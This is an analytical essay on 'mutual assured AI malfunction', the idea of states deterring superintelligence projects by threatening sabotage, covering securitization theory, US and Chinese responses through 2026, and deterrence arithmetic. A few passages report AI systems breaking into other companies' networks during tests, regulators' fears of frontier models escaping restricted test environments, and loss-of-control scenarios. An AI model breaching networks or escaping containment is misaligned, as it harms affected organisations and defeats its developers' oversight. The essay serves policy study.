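On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and killing military commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan nine days later. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, and the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had just found the country in breach of its obligations. But in March the US director of national intelligence had told Congress that her agencies did not think Iran was building a bomb. The fighting lasted twelve days and killed about a thousand people in Iran.

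The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. Russia and China condemned the American strikes, while NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said he did not consider them contrary to international law. By the definitions used here, the strikes were preventive, since Iran had no nuclear weapon and was not known to have decided to build one. They were also partly compellent, because American negotiators had spent the spring demanding that Iran give up enrichment, and the bombing punished its refusal.

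The divided response to the strikes on Iran suggests that some governments have become more tolerant of preventive attacks than they were in 1981, when even the United States condemned Israel. But Iran had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons and had agreed to inspections, so supporters of the strikes could claim to be enforcing a promise. Neither the United States nor China has made a similar promise about superintelligence.

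Iran also could not have disabled the American nuclear programme in return. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which describes a world where threats of sabotage restrain AI development, mentions two other precedents: Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War and American cyberattacks on North Korea's nuclear programme. The Allies were already at war with Germany, and in the Iranian and North Korean cases a much stronger country attacked a weaker one. These cases show that governments will sabotage a technology they fear, but in none of them did two rivals hold back because each could sabotage the other, which is what would make MAIM a balance.

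### Who gains from a mutual threat

Suppose some state is bound to win the race to superintelligence. Winning is worth 100, being dominated is worth −100, and a balance in which nobody wins is worth zero. If the winner loses control, everyone loses 1,000. The leader has a 70 percent chance of winning and the follower 30 percent. The table gives the expected value of the race to each kind of state.

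| State | Can it sabotage others? | Race with no risk of losing control | Race with a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Yes | +40 | −64 |
| Follower | Yes | −40 | −136 |
| State with weak AI but strong cyber forces | Yes | −100 | −190 |
| State with neither | No | −100 | −190 |

If superintelligence is certain to stay under control, the leader loses by accepting a balance and everyone else gains. The leader prefers the balance only when the risk of losing control is above about 4 percent. MAIM is therefore a restraint that weaker states impose on a confident leader, but it becomes a mutual benefit if the leader takes the shared danger seriously.

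Russia is the clearest example of a state with weak AI and the means to sabotage others. The people who proposed mutual assured AI malfunction wrote in Time that Vladimir Putin "has little chance of obtaining the technology first", but they still expected him to threaten an American project close to superintelligence. Russia has few large AI projects to sabotage in return, so a threat against it would have to target something else, such as its power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country in this position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

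Brazil or Kenya would gain as much as Russia if the balance held. But they could do little to maintain it and would have no say in when the others attacked. Their people would also suffer if a dispute over a datacenter led to nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend sabotage as a way to preserve a balance of power, whereas the authors' article in Time describes MAIM as "designed to maintain strategic advantage". The descriptions may differ partly because the Time article is addressed to Americans, though it also predicts that Chinese and Russian leaders will make the same threats against the United States. Both descriptions could be true. If MAIM stopped every country short of superintelligence, the country with the best AI below that limit would keep its advantage. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the balance was meant to stop the race while the United States was ahead.

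Export controls add to that suspicion. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The Time article justifies tighter controls as a way to keep computing power from "dangerous people", but it also treats the West's lead in chips as an advantage to preserve. A country that leads in chips can slow its rival by refusing export licences, which is usually legal and kills nobody. China has some leverage, and used it in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earths. But American laboratories don't rely on China for advanced chips, so China has more need of sabotage to slow its rival.

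This argument supports MAIM as well as counting against it. A rule that banned sabotage but permitted export controls would strongly favour the leading state. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat sabotage as something to expect from any threatened state, which allows the trailing state a weapon it can actually use.

The competitiveness pillar would take away some of China's ability to disrupt American AI projects. Much of the fragile chip supply chain that leaves AI projects open to disruption runs through Taiwan. The Time article calls American dependence on Taiwan "a glaring vulnerability" and recommends making more chips at home. This is sensible for a country worried about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, but it would also remove one of China's main ways to hold back an American project. The United States would be reducing its own vulnerability while telling China to accept mutual vulnerability,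 and export controls would keep China dependent on chips that others could withhold.

### Force in humanity's name

Others have proposed using force against AI projects without appealing to a balance of power. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He wrote that countries that joined should track every advanced chip and be willing to destroy, by airstrike, any datacenter that a country outside the agreement was building in defiance of the ban. He thought they should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent extinction. He also insisted that nobody should present the issue as a conflict between national interests.

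Yudkowsky's proposal is more violent than MAIM, in which missile strikes are a last resort, but it comes closer to protecting humanity as a whole. An American laboratory would be as much a target as a Chinese one, and a safe bid for dominance would be a target only because nobody could yet show that it was safe. The proposal also resembles Baruch's plan, except that Baruch's penalties were for states that broke an agreement they had made, and Yudkowsky would also bomb states that had never signed one. Treaties ordinarily bind only the countries that join them.

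His colleagues have since drafted such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. The proposal would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The draft treaty relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter to justify pre-emptive sabotage and military action, and cites the June 2025 strikes on Iran. This is an advocate's reading of the law, and it has the same trouble with imminence as MAIM, since a university with 20 unmonitored chips would break the limit without attacking anybody.

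Hobson and Olaf Corry had warned about this kind of reasoning in 2023, in response to Nathan Sears's idea of existential security. They distinguish a threat, which leads directly to harm, from a risk, which is a condition that makes harm possible later. States have traditionally used emergency powers against threats. If states also use these powers against risks, they can find a reason to intervene almost anywhere, since the conditions for a future disaster are everywhere. Hobson and Corry's example is Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they think leads to worldwide surveillance and pre-emptive policing.

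Hobson and Corry also ask who would get to speak for humanity. Powerful states have often justified wars as a defence of human life, and they fear that existential security would serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They expect a "global security elite" to run it within the existing international hierarchy. They have some reason to worry, because under the draft treaty the United States and China would be the first members of the executive council. Scher and colleagues also want few parties to have a say in changing the rules, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. An article in New Humanist raises a related concern that powerful people's fear of extinction by AI could itself endanger safety and stability.

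The treaty would, however, restrain the United States and China, the two countries that ran it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up the American lead in AI, which would be an unusual use of power for a hegemon. The greater danger is in enforcement, because the two countries would judge whether others had broken the rules, and no one could bomb them if they broke the rules together.

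Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang avoid most of this criticism because they don't ask any government to act on humanity's behalf. But they also give up the rule Baruch and Yudkowsky wanted, which would define the offence in advance and apply to whoever commits it. Until states agree on inspections and limits, the American and Chinese leaders would each decide which of the other country's projects had become intolerable.

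## Whether governments have accepted the framing

As of December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese leader appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage the other country's AI projects, and no official in either capital appears to have adopted MAIM by name. In securitization theory, a securitizing move succeeds only if the people it needs to persuade, here mostly governments, accept it. But governments can accept part of MAIM without accepting all of it. They can agree that AI is a national security matter without believing that superintelligence threatens anyone's survival, or believe that it does without concluding that they would be justified in sabotaging a rival's project.

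### Who is making the case

Wæver thought that talk of security has special force when it comes from a representative of the state. None of the three people who proposed MAIM held a government post at the time. Hendrycks is a safety researcher who runs a nonprofit. Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise it and the president, but the commission closed in 2021. Wang was then the head of Scale AI, a defence contractor. They probably had more credibility with the Pentagon than most people who warn about extinction, but they couldn't make commitments on behalf of any government.

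"Superintelligence Strategy" received its most emphatic public endorsement from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's own organization. The fund described the paper's recommendations as bolder, smarter and easier to carry out than any earlier approach to AI and national security. Praise from an affiliated group is weak evidence that anyone else was persuaded. Researchers at RAND and elsewhere took the paper seriously enough to criticize it at length, but their attention doesn't show that any government has acted on it.

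### AI as a national security matter

The Trump administration accepts that AI is a matter of national security. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged" American dominance as "a national security imperative". The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had earlier called for a Manhattan Project for AI, but this was non-binding advice to Congress. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but the programme aims to speed up scientific research with AI, not to build superintelligence.

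These documents accept part of MAIM's case but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that rivals would not tolerate a bid for monopoly, while the commission wanted the United States to get there first. Washington pursues much of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommended under their competitiveness pillar, including chip factories and military AI, but it was doing so before they wrote.

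Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked more systematically at how American institutions talk about AI. They collected 25 texts from government bodies, technical organizations, CNN and the New York Times, and labelled passages with 30 codes such as "adversary", "militarization" and "regulation". They counted how often each code appeared and which ones occurred together. They wanted to separate a threat logic from a risk logic, much as Hobson and Corry do. The threat logic justifies secrecy and exceptional measures against an adversary, while the risk logic leads officials to take precautions and add safety margins. Both differ from normal politics, in which officials weigh an issue against other goods and compromise.

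They found both logics inside the American government. The 2019 interim report of Schmidt's commission mentioned China 696 times, and "militarization" made up about 11 percent of its codings, compared with about 3 percent for "regulation." In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization was about 2 percent and regulation was 20 percent. A 2020 Congressional Research Service report had a higher share of militarization than either, at 44 percent. Two of the 25 texts, including a 2024 State Department statement, did not treat AI as a security issue at all.

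Such counts measure vocabulary, and a commission on national security will naturally write about armed forces. The counts can't show whether Congress or the public was convinced. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells noticed that the threat logic was more common under Trump's first administration and the risk logic more common under Biden's, but they had too few texts to be sure that the change of president explained the difference.

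Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells submitted their article in November 2024, before MAIM was proposed, so it describes the debate that MAIM entered. MAIM would be hard to classify in their scheme. It involves naming rivals and preparing sabotage, which fit the threat logic, but also inspections and a very low tolerance for accidents, which fit the risk logic. The two authors prefer the risk logic because it makes agreements between countries easier, though they warn that it can make insecurity feel permanent. They would eventually like AI to return to normal politics, and they point out that many proposed rules can be adopted without treating AI as an emergency. Biden's order, for example, made developers of the largest models report their training and test results, much as drug and aircraft makers already do.

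China's government has made its own security claim about AI. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and wants the state to mobilize national resources behind it (English version in Cowhig 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). Unlike Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, he represents the state, and he was addressing officials who can act on what he writes.

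*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) summarizes six risks that Chen listed. The first was to political security, because "hostile forces" could use AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply. The others were cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, American technology controls, the use of algorithms in governing society, and military AI. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, both American models, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not accuse anyone of using them against China.

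A model that finds flaws in a power company's software is a threat today, whoever wins the race to superintelligence. Chen worried mostly about the survival of Communist Party rule and the safety of Chinese infrastructure. None of his six risks was human extinction, though he wrote, as a statement of values, that AI should serve the well-being of all humanity.

### What the security label has permitted

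The strict version of securitization theory requires extraordinary measures to follow once an audience accepts a claim. The United States has taken some such measures, but they have done little to restrain the AI race. Sen. Mark Kelly's office recounts in *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Points Out Contradiction in Pentagon's Decision* that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a national security risk while American troops were using its Claude models in operations. Kelly complained that the department applies such labels to anyone who questions its leaders. The government used this unusual power against a domestic supplier, not against a rival's superintelligence project.

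Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that the Trump administration can oppose any AI slowdown as dangerous once it has made American primacy a security imperative. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of an arms race and extinction has also let AI into the armed forces without the checks that other military equipment must pass. They base this on the history of safety engineering and a close reading of company and government documents, and they ran no experiment or survey.

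Much of Khlaaf and Myers West's evidence concerns words that have changed meaning. To an engineer, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Someone else must already have decided how safe the system has to be. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI laboratories use the term for arguments about a model's general abilities, with no specific use and no agreed safety threshold. They think certifying a general-purpose model for war based on puzzle-solving tests makes as little sense as an aircraft regulator certifying "vehicles" in general.

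Engineers express the agreed limits as safety integrity levels. A system at the strictest level may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, while a system at the loosest level may fail as often as once in ten. If an AI tool screened 10,000 intelligence reports a year, the strictest level would allow one failure and the loosest would allow a thousand.

*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces hurriedly prepared to intercept the ship, and the mistake nearly led to an armed confrontation between nuclear powers.

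Khlaaf and Myers West are persuasive that testing has become looser, but less persuasive about why. Arms-race talk and lax standards have clearly gone together. They offer much less evidence that talk of extinction loosened standards, and one of their own examples suggests the opposite. They quote Vice President JD Vance's remark that nobody will win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", which dismisses such fears. People who want faster military adoption don't seem to need the threat of extinction to justify it.

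Their subject, a trend in military procurement, is much broader than MAIM. The two overlap at the competitiveness pillar, since Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want armed forces to adopt AI. MAIM also depends on reliable intelligence. If officials used a tool like the one in the Chinese ship incident to decide which datacenter was running an intelligence recursion, they might sabotage the wrong one.

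### Whether superintelligence threatens survival

American officials had to respond to this claim in September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His statement was an unusually plain securitizing move on behalf of humanity.

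President Trump rejected the framing. He said his priority was keeping the United States ahead of China, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). Days later he called himself the "Hoax Buster", as Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster*. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) describes a quiet split in his administration over whether to rein in AI.

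Trump's position is a problem for MAIM because the danger of losing control is the leading country's main reason to accept a balance in which nobody wins. A president who thinks that danger is a hoax has little reason to hold back unless he expects China to stop him.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The companies promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord created no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, though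 it left room for later laws.

Despite its name, the accord is poor evidence that Washington regards superintelligence as a threat to survival. Companies in many industries hire auditors, and anyone who expected extinction would want more than a moral obligation. In Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's terms, the accord is a mild case of the risk logic and close to normal politics. However, Anthropic, one of the signatories, warned investors in its leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

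The same day, Trump ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. If American officials now warned China against developing "Super Intelligence", the warning would literally cover all AI, including spam filters. Hendrycks and colleagues want each state to know which actions would provoke its rivals, and the new vocabulary makes those actions harder to specify.

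Members of Congress have been more receptive to warnings about survival. In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. According to a news report posted by Lieu's office, the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down models in a "loss-of-control scenario", when a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. The bill would address a gap in MAIM, which relies on foreign rivals to stop a reckless American project, by giving that job to the American government. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed halting AI development altogether.

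Most of Congress still seems to think first about staying ahead of rivals in AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, describes a House hearing called "Authoritarians and Algorithms: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Most of the talk was about beating authoritarian rivals, but some members asked well-informed questions about AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. At another session, covered in an article that Rep. Min's office posted, Republican Eli Crane asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". One expert replied that he didn't think AI would kill us, while another warned that the country could lose its competitive edge.

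The day after Chen's essay appeared, the Cyberspace Administration of China released a new AI governance framework that names "loss of control" as a core risk. Like the White House accord, it is guidance, not law. Gunitsky notes that the regulator also warned about frontier models escaping the restricted environments where developers test them. So one Chinese agency was worried mainly about hostile people using AI, and another partly about the technology itself. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that neither concern persuaded Beijing to slow down, and that it dismissed American calls to do so.

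### Whether states may sabotage a rival's project

When mutual assured destruction became American policy, McNamara told Congress how many Soviet citizens American missiles had to be able to kill. No comparable testimony exists for MAIM. The Kill Switch Act would apply to models whose developers are subject to American law, and the accord covers six American companies. Chen treated American models as a danger to China's infrastructure, but he proposed regulation and faster Chinese development in response. China's official press also emphasized his call for a domestic system to prevent and control risks, for example in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

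Governments already act to slow each other's AI. American export controls on chips are meant to hold China back, and Chen included foreign technology controls among his six risks. But wrecking a rival's training run differs from refusing to sell it chips, because it interferes with something the rival already has rather than withholding help.

Under the looser version of the theory, a securitizing move only has to make it possible to argue for an emergency measure. MAIM has come closer to meeting that test. Since 2025, strategists have debated in print when one nuclear power might disable another's datacenters. But they are a much smaller audience than a government, and many of them have argued against the idea.

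Public silence doesn't show that governments have no secret plans to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project. American speeches didn't reveal that someone was sabotaging Iranian centrifuges before Stuxnet came to light in 2010. If an outsider thinks there is an even chance that a government has such a plan, and a one in five chance that a government with a plan would reveal it, hearing nothing should lower the outsider's estimate only from 50 to 44 percent.

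Secrecy also makes it harder to identify the audience. An American president must approve a covert action in a written finding and inform Congress, but in exceptional cases he can tell as few as eight of its members. A dozen people could therefore accept that the nation's survival is at stake and authorize sabotage while everyone else still thought the argument had failed. Romaniuk and Webb's complaint that researchers can't tell when an audience has accepted a claim applies especially strongly here.

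A secret plan can prepare a government to carry out sabotage, but it can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. Chinese or American officials may have warned the other side in private, and outsiders would have no way to tell. Some sabotage may even have happened already. Large training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so a laboratory might blame its own engineers for a failure caused by sabotage.

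## Whether the threat would deter

Even a threat made in private has to change the plans of the government that hears it. David Abecassis listed seven conditions for this in *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drawing on earlier studies of deterrence. The rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing a red line, the point at which the other side will respond. The state making the threat must be able to monitor that line and explain where it is, and must have the means and the will to respond. The rival must stand to lose more than it could gain, and its leaders must care about the difference.

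MAD meets these conditions fairly well. Destroying a country with nuclear missiles requires launching them, and satellites detect a launch within minutes. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared MAIM with MAD feature by feature. They found that MAIM has no equally clear offence, that an offence would be much harder to detect, and that there is no guarantee an attack would work. They also doubted that a victim could identify its attacker or be sure of retaliating.

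Hendrycks and Khoja point out that attribution and retaliation matter less for MAIM. A state still has to see the project, recognize it as an offence and disable it. One defender of the proposal, replying under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, conceded that poor visibility and unreliable sabotage make MAIM less stable than MAD. The defender treated both as problems for later, because laboratories currently have terrible security and there are few frontier datacenters.

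### Seeing what a rival is doing

A government can try to judge how close a rival is to superintelligence by counting its chips and watching its datacenters. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that these measures can mislead, because progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with considerably less money and hardware than American companies were using for frontier models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

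Arnold worries about mistakes in both directions. American agencies might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might learn about a new model design too late. Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if recursions were rare. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that China is running one, and that American agencies would detect a real recursion 90 percent of the time but also raise the alarm 10 percent of the time when there was none. Only 32 percent of alarms would be genuine, so a president who attacked after every alarm would be wrong about two times in three.

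Arnold thinks China could monitor American AI projects more easily than the United States could monitor Chinese ones, since security at American laboratories is lax and an open society is easier to spy on. Leading Chinese firms have close ties to their government and are harder to infiltrate, though many publish their models, so Americans can at least examine the finished product. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that a regime of mutual threats is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. If only China could see its rival's projects well, American threats would do little to restrain it.

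Governments may also mistake a company's work for a state's. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research finding that Chinese military writers who reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If an American laboratory started a recursion to sell better software, Beijing could therefore see it as the US government's bid for dominance.

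Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections to reduce such mistakes, and hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to allow inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when its rival has crossed the line, but can get them only by making a threat that already works. The state could instead threaten something else its rival values, such as ordinary datacenters or the power grid, but he expects states to resist this as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can begin with what spies can already see, and that inspections can be added later. That may work as long as laboratories are as easy to penetrate as they say, but the threat would have to work before inspections begin, when states can see least of what their rivals are doing.

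Arnold fears that poor visibility could lead each side to strike first if it believed the other was about to sabotage its project. A first strike would offer less protection than in a nuclear crisis, where destroying an enemy's missiles on the ground may save the attacker's own cities. Wrecking a rival's datacenter leaves the rival's hackers and missiles untouched, so it would protect the attacker's project only if the rival needed that datacenter to strike back. Even without that protection, a country might strike first to set its rival back in the race.

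### Where the red line would go

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest drawing the red line at the start of a recursion. Abecassis thinks this is about as late as anyone could draw it. The same AI systems that write ordinary software could soon afterwards produce better AI researchers, and perhaps a cyberweapon against nuclear forces not long after that. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years. A government that needed three months to notice a recursion, confirm it and authorize an attack would have plenty of time if the recursion lasted a year, but would be too late if it lasted ten weeks.

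States could draw the line earlier, at the point when a model becomes able to automate AI research rather than when a developer uses it to do so. But Abecassis doubts that developers could tell when they had reached that point. A model trained to be good at programming will probably also be good at AI research, even if nobody intended it. Companies have often failed to predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, such as finding flaws in software. They can also make a finished model much better by training it further or giving it better tools, so a model that was below the line in March might be above it in June. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge all this from outside the company.

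Hendrycks and Khoja point to the American power grid, where a vague red line seems to deter attacks. The comparison only partly helps them, because with a recursion it is unclear whether the line has been crossed at all. Everyone would notice a national blackout, even if Washington is vague about how it would respond. Similarly, the United States does not say what it would do if China invaded Taiwan, but an invasion fleet would be unmistakable.

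The people who proposed mutual assured AI malfunction argued in Time that the United States must make its position on destabilizing projects clear for deterrence to work. But once a government has publicly named a line, a rival can go right up to it, and if the rival goes slightly over, the government has to attack or look weak. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer a mixture of announced lines, deliberate vagueness and continuing talks. The talks are probably the most useful part, since officials could discuss a particular project before either side had committed to anything.

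Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in datacenters. Both are large and slow enough that a rival could see them from outside and have years to respond. But an earlier line would also delay any benefits of the AI. A threat to stop advanced AI before anyone develops it comes close to the moratorium that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rejected, with sabotage to enforce it. They accept ordinary competition in AI because they think states can recognize the dangerous part in time. If they are wrong, states must either stop much more than the dangerous part or risk stopping nothing.

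### What sabotage could stop

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project down, and a delay may not be enough for deterrence by denial. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and save copies. If engineers noticed a week later that hackers had corrupted a training run, they could go back to the last good copy and lose about a week. Weapons that destroy hardware may miss much of it. Even Stuxnet, by his account, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A frontier project may use several kinds of chip in buildings with different operators, who could switch off the power once they saw machines failing.

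Physical attacks would do more damage, but Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Destroying a country's whole AI industry might take that many strikes, but interrupting one recursion might take only a few, if it depended on a few very large datacenters. An attacker could also target whatever is hardest to replace, such as the supply of the best chips.

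Abecassis reports on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players act as the governments and companies in an AI race. The American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects slowed but continued. He had not yet seen a game in which hacking, spying or even missile strikes stopped AI development altogether. He admits the sample is small, and players with nothing real to lose may be more willing to continue than a government would be.

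Sabotage can also work by creating doubt. Delaney's later essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that China could hide flaws in an American model, or just announce that it had. American generals might then hesitate to let the model run anything important, even if engineers searched it for months and found nothing. Such a claim would take almost no effort to make, but it would work only a few times, because a government that kept announcing flaws nobody could find would lose credibility.

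Whether a delay is enough depends on what the saboteur fears. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China, and Chinese sabotage delays it by six months. The United States could still build a superintelligence, but it would no longer be the only country with one. A government that mainly feared domination might find this as good as stopping the project. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney counted even the theft of a model as a maiming attack, because it reduces the leader's advantage. But if the United States also delayed China by six months, it would keep its lead.

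For anyone who mainly fears losing control of AI, a delay caused by sabotage helps only if people use the time to make AI safer. Two laboratories repairing sabotaged systems and trying to catch up might well cut their safety work first. A leader that lost its advantage might also have no time to spare for caution. Sabotage that preserved the balance of power could therefore make an accident more likely.

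### Whether anyone would believe it

A state that threatens sabotage can expect threats in return. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader who ordered a cyberattack on an American AI project would have to consider that possibility, and might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American policy as evidence that vague threats deter. But if the policy deters attacks on American power stations, it may also deter attacks on American datacenters, which MAIM needs rivals to be willing to carry out.

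Whether the threat would deter depends partly on how severe the threatened attack is. A government is unlikely to start a nuclear war over a corrupted training run, especially if it can't tell who corrupted it. Missile strikes are much more dangerous. Delaney notes that China appears to have no missiles able to reach the American mainland that the United States would recognize as non-nuclear. American commanders who saw one coming would have a few minutes to decide whether it was aimed at a datacenter or was the start of a nuclear war. The believable threats are therefore mostly threats of mild sabotage, which does the least damage.

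In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think officials who have never seen a superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. But if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself at great speed, they think a government might take the sort of risk the United States took over Cuba in 1962. The threat would then be most believable when, according to Abecassis, there is least time left to carry it out.

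The threat may also work only until a state has superintelligence. Mazarr argues that a state that finished its superintelligence before anyone attacked could prevent the attack, so a confident state might try to go faster. He also reports that, in early 2026, neither the United States nor China seemed to see the race the way MAIM assumes. American officials and AI executives thought they were ahead and could stay there. Most studies of Chinese officials found that they expected no sudden moment of defeat and cared as much about putting AI to use as about having the best model. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that researchers disagree widely about whether fear of defeat could lead to preventive war, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues, whose work includes research for RAND, at the low end.

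Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that spies and cyber commands will prepare the tools, and that their analysts understand the stakes. But a president or a party leader would decide whether to use the tools against a nuclear power's most valuable project, and would have to share the analysts' view of a technology nobody has seen yet. Preparations can at least make the decision easier, since a leader with a tested cyberattack has an option short of war.

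The United States could also try to defeat the threat by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardening its AI projects and hiding their progress. Wildeford and Delaney, who describe this alternative, call it risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. The defender of MAIM who replied to them thought it plausible and destabilizing. If it worked, MAIM would no longer restrain the country with the best chance of a monopoly, only those too weak to make the same promise.

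### What a racer has to lose

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat might fail to deter even if everyone believed it. A state would lose its AI programme whether it gave the programme up or rivals sabotaged it. They wrote that the two would involve "essentially the same costs", so a state might as well race and hope its rivals don't stop it.

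Suppose a state that stops gets 0. If it races and nobody interferes, it expects 70. If rivals sabotage the project, which happens with probability q, it loses the programme and a further amount C. The threat deters it only if

(1 − q) × 70 < q × C

which means that q has to be greater than 70/(70 + C).

| Extra loss if sabotaged (C) | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 0 | No chance below 100% is enough |
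| 20 | More than 78% |
| 70 | More than 50% |
| 280 | More than 20% |

If the racer loses only the programme to sabotage, as Rehman and his colleagues in effect assume, it has nothing to lose by trying. Even with a C of 20, the chance of sabotage must reach 78 percent to deter the racer. Rivals must notice the project, decide to attack and succeed. If those steps are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 92 percent. At 80 percent each, the chance of sabotage is only 51 percent, and C would have to be about 67, almost as much as the prize.

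Much therefore depends on the size of C, which the RAND critics probably underestimate. They compare sabotage with halting AI development, but MAIM requires less than a halt. A state that stops short of a recursion keeps its datacenters and can go on selling chatbots and using AI in its armed forces. If it attempted a recursion and a rival destroyed those datacenters in response, the state would lose all of this too. Hendrycks and Khoja don't quite make this argument, but it fits their hope that threats against a recursion will push developers towards less risky methods.

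The reply works better for violent sabotage than for mild sabotage. A missile that levels a datacenter takes away the state's ordinary AI business, so C is large. A cyberattack that spoils a training run leaves the building and chips intact, so C is close to zero. Governments are much more likely to order the cyberattack, but a racer has less reason to fear it. To strengthen deterrence, governments could also threaten the racer's power grid or trade. Abecassis similarly concludes that MAIM would have to rely on punishment as well as denial, with a greater risk of escalation.

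C also shrinks as a project goes on. A government can save the money for a recursion datacenter by not building it, but once the datacenter is built, that money is gone whether or not the government stops. MAIM puts its red line at the recursion, after most of the money has been spent, so the threat of waste does more to discourage a state from building the datacenter than from starting the recursion.

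The formula also overstates MAIM's deterrent effect if sabotage only delays the project. Suppose C is 20 and the state is certain that rivals will sabotage its project, but expects to recover afterwards and collect half the prize. It still gains 35 − 20 = 15 by racing. Racing is worthwhile whenever the state expects to recover more than about 29 percent of the prize. To be deterred, a government would have to believe that sabotage could prevent its project from recovering, or would be repeated each time it recovered.

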